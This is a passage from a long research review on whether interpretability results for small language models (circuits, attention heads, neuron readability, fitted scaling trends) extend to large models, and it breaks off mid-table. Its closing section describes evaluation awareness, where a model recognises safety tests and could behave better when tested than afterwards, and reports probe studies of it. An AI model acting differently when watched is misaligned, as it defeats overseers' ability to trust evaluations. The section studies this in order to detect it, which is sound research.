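Attention heads of the same type emerged at roughly the same point in training across model sizes. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Learning did not keep getting faster as models grew. On indirect object identification (IOI), the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which Tigges and colleagues tested only for performance, learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

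The procedure for IOI also stayed much the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the heads expected from the GPT-2 small account. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output, and it remained stable once the circuit had formed. The one exception was that the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate token heads found in the larger models.

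The individual heads did change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads then took over its role, and performance held steady. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, but circuit size could also fluctuate during training without any clear pattern.

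| Property | Across model sizes | During training |
|---|---|---|
| When the heads form | Similar number of tokens | Not applicable |
| Types of head in the IOI circuit | Mostly the same | Mostly the same after the circuit forms |
| Steps of the IOI procedure | Broadly the same | Stable after the circuit forms |
| Which heads do the work | No fixed correspondence | Changes, sometimes late |
| Number of components | Tends to grow | Sometimes stable, sometimes not |

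Copy suppression heads hinder the task in GPT-2 small but help with it in Pythia. These heads lower the probability of words that have already occurred and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, they include the negative name mover heads, which lower the probability of the correct name. In Pythia, they mostly lower the probability of the wrong name, because both names are already strong candidates by that stage and the heads suppress the repeated name more. Russo's condition about opposing routes guards against this kind of reversal.

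These results are still the best evidence that a circuit from a small model can be informative about a larger one. But they come from one model family with a shared architecture and training set, and from tasks that Tigges and colleagues picked because small models can do them. Almost all the models ended up performing equally well on these tasks, so a larger model had little to gain from a better method. The results therefore give little information about tasks where a better method would improve a larger model's performance. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

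### Retraining the same model

With only one trained model at each size, researchers can't tell whether a difference between two models comes from their size or from their random starting weights. Trott therefore used nine versions, each with a different random seed, of each of four Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one, and scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token as the model processed sentences from ten English stories.

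Strong 1-back attention consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in their strongest 1-back attention over training. Size made a smaller difference, with the heads in larger models appearing slightly earlier, developing faster and reaching a higher peak. The development curves of two versions of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

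The location of the heads was less consistent, even between versions of the same model. The strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 in some versions of the 14-million-parameter model and in layer 4 in others. A researcher who compared one 14-million-parameter model with one 70-million-parameter model could easily have attributed such a difference to size.

The agreement on timing is less informative than the correlations suggest, because all 36 models were trained on the same data and these heads are useful for almost any text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment doesn't establish that they contribute in the same way to each model's predictions. He deliberately chose an easy case, since a theory of generalisation that failed here would be unlikely to work for more complex circuits.

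### Architecture as a rival explanation

Frontier models differ from GPT-2 small and Pythia in more than size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each earlier token to determine how much attention each earlier token receives. It then adds up the earlier tokens' *value* vectors in those proportions. In standard attention, every head has its own weights for queries, keys and values. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. With *h* query heads and *k* shared sets, each set serves *h*/*k* heads. This reduces the memory needed to generate text, and according to Venkatesh, most deployed frontier models use it or something similar.

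Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were IOI, copying from random sequences (the test for induction) and recalling facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many it took to do 80% damage. The fact-recall figures use only questions that every model in a family could answer.

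| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Breaking induction took 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about the same size. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, and that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume.

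The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer (the rules that divide text into tokens) and training recipe. Isolating it would require training matched models with and without grouped queries.

The counts are also not directly comparable. Removing a shared set of keys and values disables every query head that depends on it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 query heads per layer share two sets, so one removal disables six heads. A count of 1 on IOI therefore means six query heads, more than the two needed in Pythia-1.4B. If the removals in the induction test worked the same way, the count of 6 could represent 6 to 36 query heads, and the figure for Pythia-1.4B falls in the middle of that range.

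The results for IOI and facts have another problem. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for both tasks are in layer 0, the first layer. Removing these heads may corrupt the input to every later layer rather than break a circuit for the task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same layer-0 head ranked highest for both IOI and facts, which is what one would expect from general damage, since the two tasks have little in common. Venkatesh removed a random middle-layer head as a control and it did no harm, but this can't rule out general damage from removing layer-0 heads. A better control would check whether the damaged model can still predict ordinary text.

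This objection doesn't apply to the induction result, because the induction heads in Qwen2.5 are in the middle and later layers. But whether a model of a given size is found to have induction can depend on the details of the test. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on Venkatesh's sequences, which repeat a single token, so it had no measurable circuit to break. In a 2026 study by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, however, it copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time from sequences that repeat five tokens.

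Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5 reorganises suddenly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and that recalling facts in the larger models depends almost entirely on layer 0. Removing all the attention heads in that layer lowered accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two. However, the text gives eight as the number of removals before the smallest model failed to recall facts, while the results table gives one. Three models are also too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

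Comparisons within each family are safer because they keep more of the training the same. From the middle model to the largest, parameters increased roughly fivefold, but the count for induction rose only from 22 to 28 in Pythia and stayed at 6 in Qwen2.5. At these sizes, a researcher choosing a stand-in for a larger system has at least as much reason to match its architecture as its parameter count.

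### One circuit or many

All of these comparisons assume that researchers can tell when two circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the Darmstadt study by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), tested this assumption in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a form of induction, the model read five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target.

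The researchers chose words from four frequency bands, based on how common the words were in Pythia's training data, and also used a mixed set. They drew three samples from each of these five sets and searched for a circuit with each sample, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, corrupts each connection in a model in turn and discards it if the output changes by less than a threshold.

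| Model | Connections in the model | Share in the circuit | Approximate number | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy kept by the shared core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.96 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.93 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.88 | 14% |

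The share of the model that belongs to the circuit falls as models get larger, but not steadily. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so it has far fewer connections that could be part of a circuit. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a circuit diagram will be. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of connections, and the circuit in the larger model is smaller. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a more lenient threshold for the larger model, and its circuit reproduced the full model's output less closely, so the difference in circuit size may partly reflect the threshold.

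Tigges and colleagues found that circuits contain more components in larger models. This is consistent with the falling share, because a circuit can gain components and still make up a smaller fraction of a larger model.

The last column concerns the connections that the search selected under all five conditions. This shared core kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that larger models nevertheless don't use different mechanisms for common and rare words. A circuit found with common words also worked on rare ones, though often less well, and the connections that seemed specific to one frequency band raised accuracy on the other bands by almost as much. In all the models except the smallest, the connections selected under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the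 shared core had lost.

The search gave inconsistent results even when the researchers repeated it with new words from the same band. In Pythia-70M, 68 to 73% of the connections appeared in all three runs, but in Pythia-1.4B only 21 to 27% did. The circuits from different samples still performed almost identically. A larger network seems to have more interchangeable routes for the same computation, and the search finds one of them partly by chance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

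Two circuit diagrams can look different while the mechanism is the same, so a poor match between a small model's diagram and a large model's is weak evidence against extrapolation. A single diagram of a larger model is also less likely to be the only valid one. Despite this variation, the familiar two-step mechanism was still present. Previous token heads were overrepresented in the shared core at every size, and heads with the typical induction pattern were overrepresented in every model above 70 million parameters.

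Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits becomes more misleading as models grow. Many studies score a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. Keeping these connections raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only this method could report that fidelity held up well in larger models when the circuit had become much less complete.

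Another search method did worse in larger models. EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used, estimates the importance of each connection instead of testing it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited it to circuits of the same size as ACDC's, its accuracy on the copying task fell from 0.24 in Pythia-70M to 0.02 in Pythia-1.4B. This doesn't overturn Tigges and colleagues' results, because they studied different tasks and let each circuit grow until it recovered 80% of the model's performance. It does show that a method can become less accurate in larger models even when the mechanism appears to still be present.

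### How far up the comparisons go

Comparing models of different sizes within one family is the closest this research comes to a controlled experiment, because the data and most of the training recipe stay the same. The comparison can reveal a trend, and it can also refute a simple extrapolation, as Yin and Steinhardt did for induction heads and few-example learning. However, how well a trend supports claims about frontier systems depends on the largest models tested.

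| Study | Smallest model | Largest model whose components the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | One layer, attention only | Large models, but with causal tests mainly in small ones |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 70 million | 7 billion |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 8 billion | 20 billion |
| Tigges and colleagues | 70 million | 2.8 billion (12 billion for performance alone) |
| Trott | 14 million | 410 million (attention patterns only) |
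| Venkatesh | 160 million | 7 billion |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 70 million | 1.4 billion |

Kimi K2 Thinking has about 140 times as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model, but only about five times as many active per token. It also has only about four times as many attention heads as Llama 2 7B (roughly 3,900 against 1,024). Applying a finding about heads to it may therefore require less extrapolation than the total parameter count suggests. However, Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike any of the Pythia or GPT-2 models.

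Computing requirements are one reason these studies don't include larger models. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the computing required, and Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuit work on much larger models, such as DeepMind's study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, has generally examined one model at a time, so it can't isolate the effect of size in the same way.

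Researchers can compare a circuit across model sizes only on tasks that the smallest model can already do, and more computing power would not remove this limit. Tigges and colleagues did not study the effects of post-training.

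## How readable single neurons are in small and large models

For several years, much of the field accepted that a single MLP neuron often has several unrelated meanings, in both small and large language models. The evidence came from toy networks, a 2014 vision model, and language models that now count as small. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata on 15 October 2026, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of it, and he works at Goodfire, the company that trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking.

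### Five features in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is *polysemantic*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) examines one possible cause, superposition, in networks small enough to understand completely. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions (in the simplest case, neurons), so the features overlap. The network can still tell them apart most of the time, as long as most of them are absent from any given input.

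Suppose a network has two neurons and five features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). With one neuron per feature, it could represent only two of them. Instead, it can give each feature a direction in the plane formed by the two neurons, with the five directions 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. A later layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the readings for features 1 to 5 are

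1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31,

which are the cosines of the angles between feature 1 and each feature in turn. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false signals, so the network correctly reports feature 1 alone.

If features 1 and 3 are both present, their activations add up and the readings become

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50.

With the same threshold, the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and omits the two that are present. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for general readers, illustrates this error with a network that may interpret "dog" and "heart" as "apple" when it represents both at the same time.

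How much such errors matter depends on how rare the features are. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more will occur together on 81% of inputs and the pentagon is useless. If each is present 1% of the time, this happens on about 0.1% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features like these. The networks represented only the most important features when features were common, and represented more of them as they became rarer.

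Both neurons in the pentagon respond to several features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that any network with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. For example, a network with two features and two neurons might place the features at 45° to the neurons' axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the network has a dimension for each feature. So finding polysemantic neurons in a large model doesn't by itself show that superposition causes them.

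### From toy networks to large ones

Elhage and colleagues described their small networks as proxies for the superposition they suspected in real ones. They also wrote that it "actually seems rare" for neurons in large language models to match clean features. Evidence from trained models seemed to support this.

*Zoom In*, which Cammarata wrote with Olah and others, gives one example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity. Cammarata now says it was the only such circuit they published, and the only one he ever saw.

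Neurons in language models looked less readable. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They scored each explanation by how much of the variation in the neuron's activation it captured. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 explained it badly, so 1.7% is better read as a minimum for the share of readable neurons.

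Researchers mostly switched from neurons to learned features, and some later fit scaling laws for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons for the switch. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. None of this evidence came from a model near the current frontier. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,700 times as many.

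### A test of scale in vision models

The superposition hypothesis also gives a reason to expect single neurons to be easier to read in larger models. If neurons take on several meanings because there are too few of them, a larger network can give more features a neuron of their own. This argument holds only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and a larger network may well learn more features too.

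Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the prediction on nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the models also differed in architecture or training data. In one case, they compared a model trained on 1 million images with a version trained on 400 million.

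In most of these models, a unit is a channel that applies the same detector across the whole image. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

Participants were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were real photographs, and less often when they were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. Units were no easier to read in models with more parameters or more training data, and they were slightly harder to read in the newest architectures than in GoogLeNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose test images with less extreme activations, participants scored much lower on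 units that had seemed readable.

This is good evidence that scale doesn't automatically make units easier to read, but it covers a narrow range of model sizes. The largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and was smaller than GPT-2 small. The test also measures whether people can predict a unit's response, not whether the unit has one meaning. A participant who sees cats and cars among the reference images can pick the cat from a new pair without knowing what cats and cars have in common.

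### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

The central example in Cammarata's essay is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had long been the standard illustration of polysemanticity. Cammarata looked at the same images again and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

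He also reinterprets the circuit that connected cars to dogs. He argues that the network isn't storing the car among the dog neurons, because later neurons would have to read it back out and none of them reads that combination.

His alternative explanation is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron's original meaning extends to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. If recursive generalization is right, a path should connect a neuron's meanings, whereas under superposition they should be close to arbitrary. Researchers can check this by following a neuron through training.

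Cammarata attributes much of what remains hard to interpret in InceptionV1 to its architecture. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, he judged 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds.

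Cammarata's comparison across sizes is consistent with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that scale made little difference. His claim about architecture is harder to reconcile with their finding that newer designs were no easier to read. However, the two results do not directly test the same thing. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and scored predictions, while Cammarata's most striking result concerns the last layer and depends on his judgement of what counts as interpretable.

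### Language models with up to trillions of parameters

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits, in which he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as *poles*. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models up to the size of Kimi K3, but the essay's summary gives no separate figure for that model.

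He also returned to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but disagreement over what counts as one meaning could move the figure much further.

Some neurons looked polysemantic because the tools were poor. A neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated functions because the tool analysed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", according to extracts in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*.

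Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. Curt Tigges, the first author, had also led the study of circuits in Pythia models of different sizes.

The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at a time. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped the situations in which each neuron is active by which components drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested what the description could predict.

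- A judge model with only the description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, for strong activations.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text rarely relates to a neuron's subject, so a vague description would often be enough. The simulation is a better test because it has to get individual tokens right, but it leaves out weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

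Cammarata wrote in the essay that the companion paper would give more detail on Kimi K3, but the paper's abstract gives results only for the Qwen model. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, and about 35 times as many active per token. The claim that neurons are readable in models with trillions of parameters therefore has much weaker published support than the claim about models with around 30 billion.

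### Support from outside Goodfire

Other researchers had also been returning to neurons. Arora and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the probability of "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, but the neuron's effect on the output is simple to state.

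In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at the same time*. A neuron could still mean one thing in a legal text and something else in a recipe, so this is a weaker result than one main meaning per neuron. It may be enough for someone who only wants to explain a particular output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, and they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword search.

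### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. The worry is serious because a clever enough person can find something in common between almost any two things. If "V shape" counts as one meaning, perhaps "things people own" should too, and loosening the definition this way can raise the share of clean neurons without any discovery about the network.

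Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on how one counts weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing, and says he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. He thinks the reason meanings share a neuron matters more, because if the network treats them as similar, the grouping is informative even when it takes two or three words to describe.

That reply explains why the exact percentage may not matter, but it doesn't show that a proposed common meaning is real. Testing what the meaning predicts can show this. "V shape" implies that the neuron should respond to the corner of a pool table and not to round objects, which "cats and cars" doesn't imply. For language models, the companion paper's tests answer Nanda better than the 90% figure does, because a loose description should do badly at simulating the neuron's activation on individual tokens.

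Nanda's other objection is that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they have found everything. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Weak activations are an obvious place to miss something, and the companion paper shows only that removing them has a small effect on average.

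Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This can be true even if 90% of poles have one main job, because knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing how the parts work together.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that it has since held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks. Some of the most enthusiastic public reactions came from OpenAI staff. These interests are a reason to want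 independent measurements, especially where the evidence is Cammarata's own judgement of samples he selected. Outsiders can make those measurements on the Qwen models, because the weights are public.

### Separating model size from better tools

Thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The model changed from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B, and the tools improved. The criterion changed from whether an explanation captures more than half of a neuron's variation to whether the neuron is judged to have one main function. The later audit also counted positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with a different meaning at each pole could count as two clean poles.

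The share for GPT-2 XL rose from 1.7% to about 70% with no change in the model's weights. That rise accounts for 68 of the 88 percentage points of apparent improvement, so most of the improvement cannot be an effect of scale. The remaining 20 or so points reflect everything that differs between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, including size, architecture, training data and the switch to poles. It is unclear how much of the 68 points comes from better tools and how much from a looser criterion. Scoring the new explanations of GPT-2 XL by the 2023 criterion would separate the two.

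| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine vision models | Test | Size, data, architecture | No gain from scale |
| Cammarata, retrained InceptionV1 | Size and data | Architecture | Last layer from almost no readable neurons to 99–100% |
| Cammarata, InceptionV1 at many sizes | Basic design | Size, 300-fold | Readable throughout, with broader concepts in small versions |
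| GPT-2 XL, 2023 and 2026 | Model | Tools and criterion | 1.7% to about 70% |
| GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Researcher | Size, architecture, data, unit counted | About 70% to about 90% |

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) isolates the effect of size better, though it measures how many neurons matter, not what they mean. It applied a version of the companion paper's first test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that had to remain active on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%.

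| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, so the number needed still increased about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look simpler if only the share is reported, and more complex if only the number is. The number matters more for explaining a single output. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear meaning, a full account of one token would involve hundreds of thousands of them.

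inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure for Goodfire's model depends on what one counts. The companion paper kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but it left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed down to 12%. This is an unreviewed post from a pseudonymous account, but it gives exact thresholds for public models, which makes it easier to check than a judgement about meaning. Its planned follow-up will test the 90% claim directly.

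Cammarata thinks neurons are easier to interpret in larger models because they learn to respond to a narrower, more recognisable range of things. The vision models he retrained fit this view. Comparing Qwen3-32B with GPT-2 XL can't test it in language models because the two differ in too many ways. An audit of several sizes within one model family, using the same tools and criterion, would be much more informative.

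Whether single neurons are readable in closed commercial models remains an open question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect some of Goodfire's work to transfer, but notes that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to architectures that laboratories keep private. The earlier belief that neurons are not clean was extended from small models to large ones before anyone had checked it there. Assuming that neurons in closed frontier models are clean because those in Qwen3-32B seem to be would be the same kind of unchecked extrapolation.

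## Trends fitted across model sizes and extended to larger models

Researchers who can't examine a very large model can measure a quantity in smaller models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the value at the larger size. This prediction is easier to check than a general claim that small and large models are alike, because it is a specific number, with a margin of error if the researchers calculate one.

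The usual curve is a power law, *y* = *A* × *N*ᵇ, where *N* is the parameter count and *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of *N* multiplies *y* by the same factor, so the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best-known of these trends describe how language models' performance improves with size and computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have held as model size grew by a factor of about a million, but they are empirical and may not hold beyond the range observed so far. Interpretability researchers have usually fitted their trends over a much narrower range, with the largest model ten to a few hundred times the size of the smallest.

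### The uncertainty of a prediction at one trillion parameters

Suppose someone measures the share of a behaviour that one kind of attention head explains in six Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million and 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They plot it against *x* = log₁₀ *N*, which runs from 7.85 to 9.45 for these models and equals 12 for a model with a trillion parameters. They fit a straight line and calculate the residual spread *s*, the typical distance between the points and the line. The standard error of a prediction at a new size *x*₀ is

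*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / *S*ₓₓ),

where *n* is the number of models, *x̄* is the mean of *x*, and *S*ₓₓ is the sum of the squared distances from that mean. Under the root, the 1 stands for the scatter of individual models, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Here *n* = 6, *x̄* = 8.71 and *S*ₓₓ = 1.83. Six points minus two fitted constants leave four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction.

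| Size predicted | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 510 million (middle of the data) | 1.08 *s* | ±3.0 *s* |
| 32 billion (active parameters of Kimi K2 Thinking) | 1.71 *s* | ±4.8 *s* |
| 1 trillion (total parameters of Kimi K2 Thinking) | 2.66 *s* | ±7.4 *s* |

If the data points typically lie 3 percentage points from the fitted line, the prediction for a model with a trillion total parameters is uncertain by 22 percentage points either way. Using the active parameter count instead reduces this to 14 percentage points. The Pythia data can't show which count to use, because Pythia models aren't mixture-of-experts models.

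Even ±7.4 *s* is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the straight line continues from 2.8 billion to a trillion parameters, a factor of about 360, when the data cover a factor of only 40. It also assumes that the target is a larger Pythia model. Six measurements below 3 billion parameters can't test either assumption.

### Evaluation awareness

A model's activations may contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It worries them because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during the test than afterwards. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for it in open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a probe for each layer by taking the difference between the average activations for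 the two kinds of prompt, using 203 pairs. They then measured how well each probe separated the two kinds in another 400 prompts.

Their score was based on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the best layer in each model, they plotted how far the AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size, and they described the growth as a power law that enables "forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models".

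The evidence is too thin to extend the trend to larger models. Chaudhary and colleagues give no exponent or measure of fit for their power law, so readers can't calculate a prediction or an interval from it. They count 15 models but name only ten from the four families in the trend, and only one of those ten has more than 27 billion parameters. They left out the Qwen models, citing reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark material, but their appendix shows that evaluation awareness in Qwen did not rise with size. They measure evaluation awareness by how far AUROC is from chance, which can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually fail. Picking the best layer also favours deeper models, as Gröger and colleagues found with similarity scores.

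In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment.

| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
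| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

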